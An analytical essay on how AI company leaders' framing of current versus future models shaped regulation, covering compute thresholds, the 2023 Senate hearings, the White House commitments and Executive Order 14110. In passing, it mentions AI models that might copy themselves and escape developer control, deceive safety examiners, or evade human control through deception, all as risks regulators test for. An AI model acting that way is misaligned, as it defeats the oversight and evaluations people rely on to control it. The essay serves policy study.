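# How AI Company Leaders Describe Their Current Models, and What It Does to Regulation

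## The leaders' message and how a rule decides which models it covers

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the heads of the leading artificial intelligence companies have often told the public and legislators that current models are limited tools that make mistakes and need supervision, and that far more powerful ones are close. During 2026 several of them revised the first claim, and by the end of the year they were saying that existing models already warrant binding rules and a slower pace.

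The companies are the frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded; and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. General-purpose models can perform a wide variety of tasks, and frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given date. But *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) found no single agreed definition of frontier AI. Some definitions compare a model with its best contemporaries, others depend on whether it could endanger public safety, and governments often use the amount of computing that went into it.

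The terms for future AI systems also lack agreed definitions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Some leaders expect to get from AGI to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors.

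A customer who learns that a chatbot is limited has reason to check its answers, and an investor who learns that a much stronger one is near has reason to pay for it. A legislator who hears both has reason to put off rules for today's models but also to get the law ready for powerful ones. So one cannot tell from the message alone whether it should hasten or delay regulation. The issue is the message's framing, which is what a speaker chooses to stress. Here, that is how capable or dangerous current models are compared with coming ones, and this emphasis can have effects even when it is accurate.

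Leaders have delivered their message in several kinds of statement, which deserve different weight. A leader who testifies under oath, as Altman did before a Senate subcommittee in 2023, speaks to people who may write the law and risks prosecution for lying. Essays have room for conditions and probabilities that interviews usually leave out, though interviews also include unscripted remarks. Lobbying papers come closest to legal text because companies use them to ask for specific provisions.

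### Three possible effects and the evidence for each

The message could have influenced whether legislators act, which models their rules cover, and what the public believes. Any of these can change without the others. For example, a parliament may legislate quickly but exempt every existing model, or the public may grow alarmed without legislators acting.

Regulatory urgency is how soon and how forcefully legislators and officials think they must act. Good evidence that a leader's claim affected it would be legislators who give the claim as their reason and then move sooner than comparable colleagues who never heard it. A hearing followed by a bill is much weaker evidence, since the bill may have been in draft for months. For example, OpenAI published a lobbying paper, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, 2026, one day after a White House executive order on AI, in the same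 week that Altman met congressional leaders, and alongside a bipartisan draft bill in the House, according to Khan (2026), a close reading of the paper that shares its title. Any of these events may have prompted another, or all of them may have had a common cause, and their timing alone doesn't show which.

The drafting record is the place to look for evidence that the leaders' message affected which models a rule covers. An explanatory memorandum that exempted current models because they lack dangerous capabilities, in language close to a company's submission, would be strong evidence. A threshold set above every existing model would not be, because a drafter might have chosen it for other reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives one such reason: models beyond the current frontier are the most important to include, since they may have unprecedented abilities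 that are hard to predict, and there are few of them. When several laws use the same threshold, they may also be repeating a single decision. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order remains the reference point for most American state bills.

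Public belief is easier to study, at least in principle. Researchers can show a leader's statement to a random half of a survey sample and compare the answers. A change in polls over a year is much weaker evidence of the statement's effect, because people also used the products and read the news during that year. The outcome to measure is calibration, meaning how accurately people judge what AI can do now and predict what it will soon do. A person who underrates current models may have listened to a chief executive, or may have tried an old free chatbot once and not used one since.

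Several other causes could explain the same record, most obviously events. CSIS links a marked rise in the Trump administration's concern about frontier AI to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly explored government review of models before release. But events can't be fully separated from what leaders say, because a company's announcement about its own model is both. Elections are another possible cause. The administration that took office in 2025 shifted federal policy from managing risk towards deregulation, largely citing competition with China, which is a reason for light rules regardless of what anyone says about current models.

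The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from the effect of the leaders' framing, because lobbying often includes that framing. But much lobbying is about the cost of a particular clause and makes no claim about capability. CSIS describes how mandatory outside evaluation of models appeared in drafts of the New York and California laws and was dropped amid industry opposition. Political scientists use the term regulatory capture when such pressure shapes regulation to serve the companies it is meant to control. Leaders may also be fitting their message to what legislators already seem willing to pass, or both groups may be reacting to better models.

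### Ways to draw a rule's scope

A rule's scope determines which models it covers, called its covered models, and is separate from what the rule requires. Licensing, or pre-release approval, requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before building or releasing a model. A transparency law makes developers publish safety procedures and report incidents, but leaves them free to release. Pacing would deliberately slow gains in capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In the United States, federal law may also preempt state law on the same subject, meaning that it overrides or blocks it. None of this affects a model outside the rule's scope. A strict licensing law that covers no existing model changes little for current products when it takes effect.

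A rule scoped by use attaches duties to what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants, so it covers existing products however modest their abilities. This approach suits those who accept the distraction argument, the claim that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and rules away from the harms of existing products. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that it can be very broad. A Texas bill under consideration until March 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on access to jobs or services. They think it might have applied to an employer who used a chatbot to draft a job description. They add that users are badly placed to detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

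A rule can define the models it covers by relative or absolute capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a relative definition, under which frontier AI means general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. Such a definition always covers something that already exists, whereas an absolute one, such as one based on the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, covers nothing until somebody finds that ability in a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the absolute form creates a perverse incentive, because a developer who would come under the rule by discovering a dangerous property has a reason not to look for it.

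Legislators have therefore often used a compute threshold, which applies a rule only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. Heim and Koessler defend it as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before they begin, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it rises with cost, so a threshold spares small firms. But they consider compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use tests of the model to decide which precautions to require.

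Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the company instead. Their sample clause covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, though a rule can also use annual revenue. On its own, either test can cover everything the company does, including its older models and those it uses only internally. Several state laws require a company-size test to be met in addition to a compute threshold, so they cover less than the compute threshold alone would.

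Finally, a rule may use release dates to decide which models it covers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, note that the duties in the European Union's AI Act might not apply to models already on the market when those duties began in August 2025. This method exempts today's models more directly than any other, though a drafter may choose it simply because they think it unfair to impose new duties on finished work.

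### A worked example

Thresholds count the total operations in a whole training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, and also CSIS, mistakenly expand the term as operations "per second", which measures the speed of a chip.

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that tracks AI models, explains the usual shortcut. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again. That makes six in all:

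training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 2.8 × 10^11 parameters and 1.3 × 10^13 training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13), or about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is more than twice a threshold of 10^25 but only 22 percent of a threshold of 10^26, so only the lower threshold covers the model. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

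The example is about the size of GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on hardware and training time. The shortcut also gives the same figure as an example in the European Commission's guidelines. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that example as 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

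In practice the inputs are uncertain because many developers do not publish them. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. The law must also say what counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, while a recital of the EU Act also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 observers put the work after the main run at 10 to 20 percent of the total. At 20 percent, the example rises to about 2.7 × 10^25, which does not change which rules cover it but would push a model just under a threshold over it.

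### What happens to a fixed line

If legislators set the threshold at 10^26 when the largest model stands at 2.2 × 10^25, every existing model is exempt. According to Heim and Koessler, such a choice should mean that the regulator judges that no current model has worrying capabilities. That judgement is the first half of the leaders' message, whether or not the legislators got it from them.

The exemption is temporary. Training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest run would pass 10^26 in about thirteen months. It took longer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies the first model above the line as xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4. It projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, as chips improve and more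 firms can afford runs of that size. Kumar and Manning forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. They also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and found that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

So far, fewer models are publicly known to have passed 10^26 than were projected. In May 2026, CSIS counted only three in Epoch AI's data, including GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI had earlier estimated at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold. Either growth has been slower than expected or outsiders can no longer see it well. It is still fairly clear that training compute is rising, and Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

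A fixed compute threshold can also miss models it was meant to cover. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved its answers by using more computing on each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Yet *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing compute thresholds and found none that attached a duty to the computing a model uses when it runs.

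### Acting too early or too late

These choices involve a difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, regulators could easily change its course but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, people and firms depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for general-purpose AI, in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

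A threshold above the frontier is meant to let legislators act while the industry can still adapt, with duties that begin only when larger models arrive. But legislators must then choose the proxy before they know what will make those models dangerous. The 2023 executive order settled on training compute, and o1 appeared less than a year later. A regulator with power to update the threshold can partly correct a poor choice, if it has the expertise. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it would, and argue that early rules should mainly produce evidence, by showing officials and the public what the companies are building. Without such rules, legislators who want to know how close the stronger models are depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell them.

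## 2023: senators hear that today's systems are tools and later ones need licences

On December 10, 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Altman wrote on Twitter that the chatbot was "incredibly limited" but good enough at some things to make people overestimate it. He said it was a mistake to rely on it for anything important yet, and called it a preview of progress. This was sound advice for users, because ChatGPT often invented facts. Five months later, he described OpenAI's models in much the same way to senators who were deciding what to regulate.

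By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking every lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it. So people were already publicly debating whether to hold back the next models when Altman came to Washington.

### Altman's testimony in May

On May 16, 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the first of a series of hearings on AI. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened by playing a recording of a software imitation of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and must not repeat that failure with AI.

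In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called current models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and compared them to a phone's autocomplete. The model repeatedly predicts a likely next word, and its answers can be wrong because the likeliest words are not always the accurate ones. This is a fair account of how a language model produces text, but a legislator can learn little from it about what the model can do. As Altman noted in the same passage, a system that predicts words well enough can also write working computer code. He also reported that the bank Morgan Stanley was using GPT-4 to search its research and that the payments company Stripe was using it to help detect fraud. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing the model before release, and had asked an outside group to check whether it could carry out certain actions autonomously.

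His spoken answers had the same mixture. He urged senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", good at tasks rather than whole jobs, but predicted that it would automate some jobs entirely. He defended releasing current systems while they were relatively weak and deeply imperfect, because people and institutions could then get used to the technology and work out what rules it needed before anyone built something very powerful.

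Altman wanted later systems to be licensed. His written statement proposed licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for specifics, Altman described a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. It would test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and outside experts would audit the results.

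Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. She also pointed out that the government could require labels on AI-generated images without licensing. Altman agreed, and replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it as the technology approached AGI, which he thought might take a long time, and Hirono said she agreed.

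In this exchange, Altman used the limits of current models to set the scope of a rule, and Hirono accepted it. She had raised the point herself, and it concerned only licensing. Elsewhere in the hearing, Altman supported measures that would have applied to existing products: labels on generated content, published test results with independent audits, a right for users to keep their data out of training, and clearer consumer protection law.

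Altman had given a different answer less than an hour earlier, when Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence. Altman said yes, added that OpenAI had been calling for this, and agreed that an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence. He mentioned no exemption for GPT-4, so a senator who heard only this exchange could reasonably have concluded that he wanted products already on sale to be licensed.

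Altman also did not settle where the threshold would lie. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told him that any law would have to define its scope and asked him to try drafting that section. Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest, though regulators would have to move it, perhaps downwards as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the capabilities that would make a model subject to licensing. Pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to help create new biological agents and the ability to persuade or manipulate people. The second might well have covered GPT-4. Altman had already told Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that the models' capacity to manipulate people was one of his greatest concerns with an election a year away. Another witness had cited an unpublished study in which opinionated chatbots changed users' views. Altman's examples deserve only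 modest weight because he had asked to answer Ossoff in writing, but nobody at the hearing established that the threshold would exempt every existing model.

Altman also said less about future catastrophe than his earlier writing would suggest. Blumenthal quoted his statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but supposed that he might have been referring to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. He said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" only after another witness remarked that he had never named his worst fear. *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published that week in the newsletter Understanding AI, found this vague and cited an interview from earlier that year in which he had described the worst case as "lights-out for all of us". His answers at the hearing suggest that he was not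 trying to frighten senators about future models.

### Two other ways to draw the line

The other witnesses agreed that current models were limited but disagreed with Altman about which models to regulate. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a longstanding critic of the technology, thought AGI might be fifty years away, but he considered current models dangerous because of their limits. He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent newspaper article as evidence. He proposed a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, before any company released a system to about 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Because the review depended on the number of users, it would have applied to products as widely used as ChatGPT,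 regardless of how intelligent they were.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, described AI in almost the same words as Altman, calling it "just a tool". She concluded that Congress should regulate how people use it. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, where companies would have to assess the effects of their systems and test them for bias. She saw no need for a new agency because existing regulators could act at once. She also warned against failing to hold companies responsible for harm they were already causing. Hirono objected that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule about uses might not be enough.

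Calling AI a tool does not by itself exempt it from regulation. Altman and Montgomery both used the description, but Altman called for licences for later models and Montgomery for immediate duties on current uses. Their proposals differed because they disagreed about where the danger comes from, and perhaps also because IBM sold AI to other companies for particular purposes, while OpenAI sold general-purpose models to anyone.

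Understanding AI reported that Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, was "a little perplexed" by Altman's licensing scheme, which did not resemble existing proposals. Supporters had not explained how it would work. The newsletter added that a model capable of deceiving people might also deceive the examiners in an FDA-style test. It also warned that licences could protect Google and OpenAI from new competitors. Altman had told senators that regulatory pressure should fall on the leading companies and spare start-ups, and Marcus had warned that any new agency risked regulatory capture. The newsletter advised waiting a year or two before passing a major law, because the technology was changing too fast to predict. The leaders' message can support this argument for delay, though the writer disagreed with Altman about licensing.

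### OpenAI on superintelligence and the statement on extinction

Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a more explicit version of his argument in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict deployment. They also made an early proposal for pacing, suggesting that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability grew each year. Company leaders took up that idea in earnest more than three years later.

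The founders proposed leaving current models out of scope. They wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Today's systems had risks, they said, but these seemed "commensurate with other Internet technologies", and society's likely ways of handling them seemed appropriate. They added that applying similar standards to much weaker technology would water down the focus on superintelligence.

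Of everything the leaders published in 2023, this comes closest to an argument against strict rules for existing models. It is hard to reconcile with the hearing, where senators of both parties had just spent a morning describing internet regulation as a failure. When Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he was not sure he was happy with how online platforms had turned out, Altman replied, "Me, either." Altman had also told another senator that ChatGPT was not social media and needed a different response. A comparison with other internet technologies would not reassure people who held those views.

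The threshold had also moved. Altman had told Hirono that licensing was for the approach to AGI, whereas OpenAI defined superintelligence as dramatically more capable than AGI. The two positions are compatible if national licences come first and an international inspectorate later. But the founders did not quantify either threshold, so a legislator could not have told from either source how many years of new models would remain exempt.

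On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading academic AI researchers. The statement doesn't say when the risk might arise, propose a policy or mention current models. That made it easy for people with very different policy views to sign, and it leaves open whether legislators should act soon.

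### Amodei gives a date

Amodei did give a date when he appeared before the same subcommittee on July 25. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks by time. Short-term risks were problems that existing models already caused or soon would, including bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation. Medium-term risks were two to three years off, when models might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction. Long-term risks came from systems with enough autonomy to escape human control, which at the extreme might threaten all of humanity.

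He asked senators to concentrate on the medium term. For six months Anthropic had worked with biosecurity specialists to study whether models could supply the expert knowledge without which biological weapons are hard to produce. He said current models could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them unless developers put safeguards in place.

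The extrapolation rests on a rule of thumb. Amodei measured a system's power roughly as the number of chips used in training, times their speed, times the efficiency of the algorithms. He put growth in the number of chips at two to five times a year, in their speed at two times every one to two years, and in algorithmic efficiency at about two times a year. Doubling every two years is about 1.41 times a year, so the lowest and highest rates are:

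2 × 1.41 × 2 ≈ 5.7 times a year

5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

These give an increase of between 32 and 400 times after two years, and between about 180 and 8,000 times after three. Increases of this size support his claim that policy should aim at where the technology would be rather than where it was, but they do not show how large an increase a model would need to complete the missing steps in biology. For that he relied on the unpublished study, whose details he offered to senators in private. He had good reason not to publish them, but the public therefore could not check the most important part of the forecast.

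Amodei's proposals would also have covered models closer to existing products than Altman's licence would. New models would have to pass safety tests during development and again before release. The tests would put national security first, but could also cover bias, misinformation and child safety. They would have applied to the successor to Claude 2, which Anthropic had released that month, but not to Claude 2 itself. Unusually for a chief executive whose company would have had to comply, Amodei acknowledged that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

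The two scientists who testified beside Amodei wanted similarly broad rules. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Bengio thought that human-level AI might arrive within a few years or a few decades, and asked for licences and independent audits. Russell doubted that language models amounted to AGI, but he also supported licensing and wanted companies to recall systems that defamed real people or helped terrorists build biological weapons. Neither ran an AI company, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for why they sounded so much like Amodei.

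### What senators did with the testimony

The senators liked Altman. Durbin called the May hearing historic because he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. After the hearing, Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, compared AI to the car, which several federal agencies regulate, and said it would be unacceptable for Congress to do nothing.

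It is harder to say that the testimony made the senators feel more urgency. Blumenthal had called for testing, disclosure, limits on use and legal liability in his opening statement, before Altman spoke, citing social media as the reason. Chris Coons of Delaware gave the same reason. When Altman said near the end that later systems might not be "super far" away, Blumenthal replied that the increased danger might be closer than many people appreciated. He had already spoken to Altman privately, so the transcript doesn't establish where he got that view.

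The connection between witnesses' warnings and proposals for regulation is easier to see in July. Blumenthal had read the written statements, and in his opening remarks he said several witnesses put the worst biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. Amodei had written two to three years, described the danger as a risk rather than an expectation, and said it depended on safeguards being absent. Blumenthal left out all three qualifications, and each omission made the danger sound more urgent. He then endorsed a new agency and licensing for companies engaged in high-risk AI development.

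Witnesses had testified earlier that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, should not protect AI companies. Blumenthal said that, "based on that feedback", he and Hawley had introduced a bill to make this explicit. The bill dealt with harm from generative AI already in use, so the clearest link between testimony and legislation in these two hearings concerns current systems rather than future models. The witnesses may have changed little, though, since Blumenthal said in May that about fifteen years earlier he had wanted to abolish Section 230, and Hawley had his own plan to let injured people sue.

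Leach (2026) studied this process more systematically in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She examined about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, classifying witnesses by the interests they represented and coding short passages by theme. Three beliefs recurred among industry witnesses and senators: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that carries American values and must stay ahead of China's. Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism.

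Leach found that senators often repeated claims about AI's benefits without the witnesses' qualifications. In May, for example, Altman had said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal's treatment of Amodei's forecast suggests that claims about danger also lost their qualifications. Senators were not the only ones to change what witnesses had said. Altman had said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", which Bengio quoted to the subcommittee as "terribly wrong".

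Her study cannot show that industry gave senators these beliefs, because it does not compare them with legislators who did not hear the testimony. In some of her examples, the senator spoke before the industry witnesses did. She quotes Durbin's praise for the potential of AI, but he said it before any witness had spoken. She pairs Booker's remark that the genie will not go back in the bottle with a similar one from an executive at the chip company Nvidia, who testified four months later.

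Leach's witness counts are also inconsistent. She gives 21 witnesses in her methods and 16 in her findings, where she says ten came from industry. Her appendix lists 21 but places only eight of them solely in the current technology industry, which hardly supports her statement that participants overwhelmingly represented that industry. She is critical of the technology and writes that AI models copy rather than learn. This may explain her claim that Altman and Blumenthal were unwilling to consider rules that would slow development or limit the companies' power. Both rejected a six-month pause, but they supported licences that a regulator could refuse. Her paper is better evidence of what participants said to one another than of why they believed it.

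*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports an experiment in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. They randomly varied whether the message told a story or offered expert information, and recorded whether recipients followed it up. Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did, even on such a technical subject. It is therefore plausible that a vivid account of future AI can win attention without much evidence behind it. But following up an email does not show that a legislator would support a bill, and the experiment did not compare claims about current models with claims about later ones.

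### The distraction argument

Critics were making the distraction argument by the spring of 2023. The researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, responded to the open letter calling for a pause. They said the letter focused on hypothetical risks while companies exploited workers, took data without permission and concentrated power in a few hands. Their complaint was about priorities and did not depend on the leaders being insincere.

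In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) proposes a motive for AI executives' warnings. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decisions, he recounts how American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. He argues that AI executives did something new by directing attention to far greater harms that their products might one day cause. In his view, this made discrimination and deepfakes look minor and made the companies look like the only people able to control what they were building.

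Kayser-Bril points out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that companies had accepted in the United States. Kayser-Bril also observes that none of the executives who signed the letter calling for a pause went on to pause. He doubts that they agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked.

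The argument is strongest when it makes no claim about executives' motives. Legislators have limited time and staff. A licence for models that nobody has built costs a company nothing this year, while a rule about bias or copyright may cost it a great deal, so even an honest executive will find the licence easier to support. Officials who worry about superintelligence also need expert advice, and much of it comes from the labs. OpenAI's essay supports this version of the argument, because the company's founders explicitly asked that strict standards not extend to current technology. Amodei told senators that short-term risks were important but spent most of his statement on other matters. Blumenthal said in May that many industries tell Congress they favour rules but never support the particular rules being proposed.

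The hearings give less support to the claim that talk of future risks draws attention away from current ones. In May senators asked mainly about elections, jobs, copyright, privacy, children and liability. Near the end, Altman said they had spent most of the time on current risks, which he thought appropriate, and asked them to make some time for later ones. Marcus, a critic of the industry, agreed that they had "hardly talked at all" about long-term risk. In July Blumenthal opened with engineered pandemics, but his first question to the witnesses was about misinformation in the 2024 election. Future risks may have displaced current ones later, when drafters chose which provisions to keep. Researchers have since run experiments on whether this happens to the public.

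Obsolete's essay *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* gives the fullest reply on motive, comparing what technology executives have said about extinction. Most leaders of the industry's richest companies played down the fear, though one would expect them to spread it if it served the industry. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared the technology to a microwave oven. Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company to say plainly that AI might end humanity.

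However, the companies have different interests, which weakens the inference. Licensing would hurt Meta, which gave its models away for others to build on, and might hurt Nvidia, which sold chips to everyone. OpenAI could expect to get a licence and might benefit if competitors could not. Microsoft is harder for the critics to explain, because its chief executive dismissed the danger even though the company had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and stood to gain from anything that protected it.

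The dates are stronger evidence against the claim that company leaders invented the fear of AI to sell a product or delay a law. Altman published the sentence that Blumenthal later read to him in February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded. Musk had been warning about AI for about as long. Obsolete also recounts a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm. At least one executive, then, expected such warnings to bring on regulation rather than delay it. Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. By November 2023 he was saying that he did not think humanity would go extinct, and the following year Amodei published a long essay on the benefits of AI. If they had invented the fear for sales or to delay a law, they would have had little reason to drop it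 just as both aims became more valuable.

This makes it likely that the leaders meant what they said about future systems, but it doesn't show whether they were right about current ones. Altman could sincerely fear superintelligence and still underrate the harm GPT-4 might do. His fear might even contribute to that mistake, since almost any existing problem looks manageable compared with extinction.

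## 2023 to early 2024: the first rules and the models they covered

On July 21, 2023, four days before Amodei testified, President Biden announced that seven AI companies had accepted a list of voluntary safety commitments. Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, and two days later governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England issued a joint declaration. European Union negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024. All four documents singled out the most advanced general-purpose models but set different thresholds for which models counted. GPT-4, the strongest model on sale in 2023, fell below the thresholds in the two American documents but was covered by the other two.

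### The White House commitments

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. They accepted the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which has eight commitments and a clause on scope. Where a commitment mentions particular models, the clause limits it to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The released models that a new one would have to surpass include GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2.

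Five of the eight commitments have this limit. In those five, the companies promised to test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to protect the weights (the parameters) of unreleased models, to reward outsiders who find flaws, to mark AI-generated sound and images, and to publish reports on what each model can and cannot do. The other three commitments are vaguer and have no such limit. They cover sharing information about risks, research on problems such as bias, and using AI for purposes such as detecting cancer.

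Released models had to be exempt from some of the promises, such as those to test models before release and to guard unreleased weights. But OpenAI could have offered rewards for finding flaws in GPT-4, or published a fuller report on it, as easily as for a later model. In May, Altman had told senators that he supported labels on generated content and published test results for products already in use, but the pledge his company signed two months later required neither for any model then on the market.

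Within days, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, approved of the focus on stronger models but noted that the pledge would not apply to new systems no more capable than GPT-4 (CNAS, 2023). The pledge also seemed to leave out specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth. Meta had released Llama 2 three days before the announcement, and under the clause it could have kept releasing models up to GPT-4's level without testing them. The clause also included no way to measure whether one model was "overall more powerful" than another, so each company would have to judge for itself.

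The scope had changed by the time a second group of companies signed in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered a company's next model if it was more advanced than that company's previous best, even if it was far weaker than GPT-4. Existing models remained exempt. Few of the new signatories had models close to OpenAI's, so they would have promised very little under the July wording.

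### The executive order

Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to impose mandatory duties on companies. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that stop users from using these abilities.

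One could argue that GPT-4 met this definition, but a second provision determined which models companies had to report. It required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary set them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Training GPT-4 had taken about a fifth of that, and no general-purpose model is known to have exceeded the threshold when Biden signed the order.

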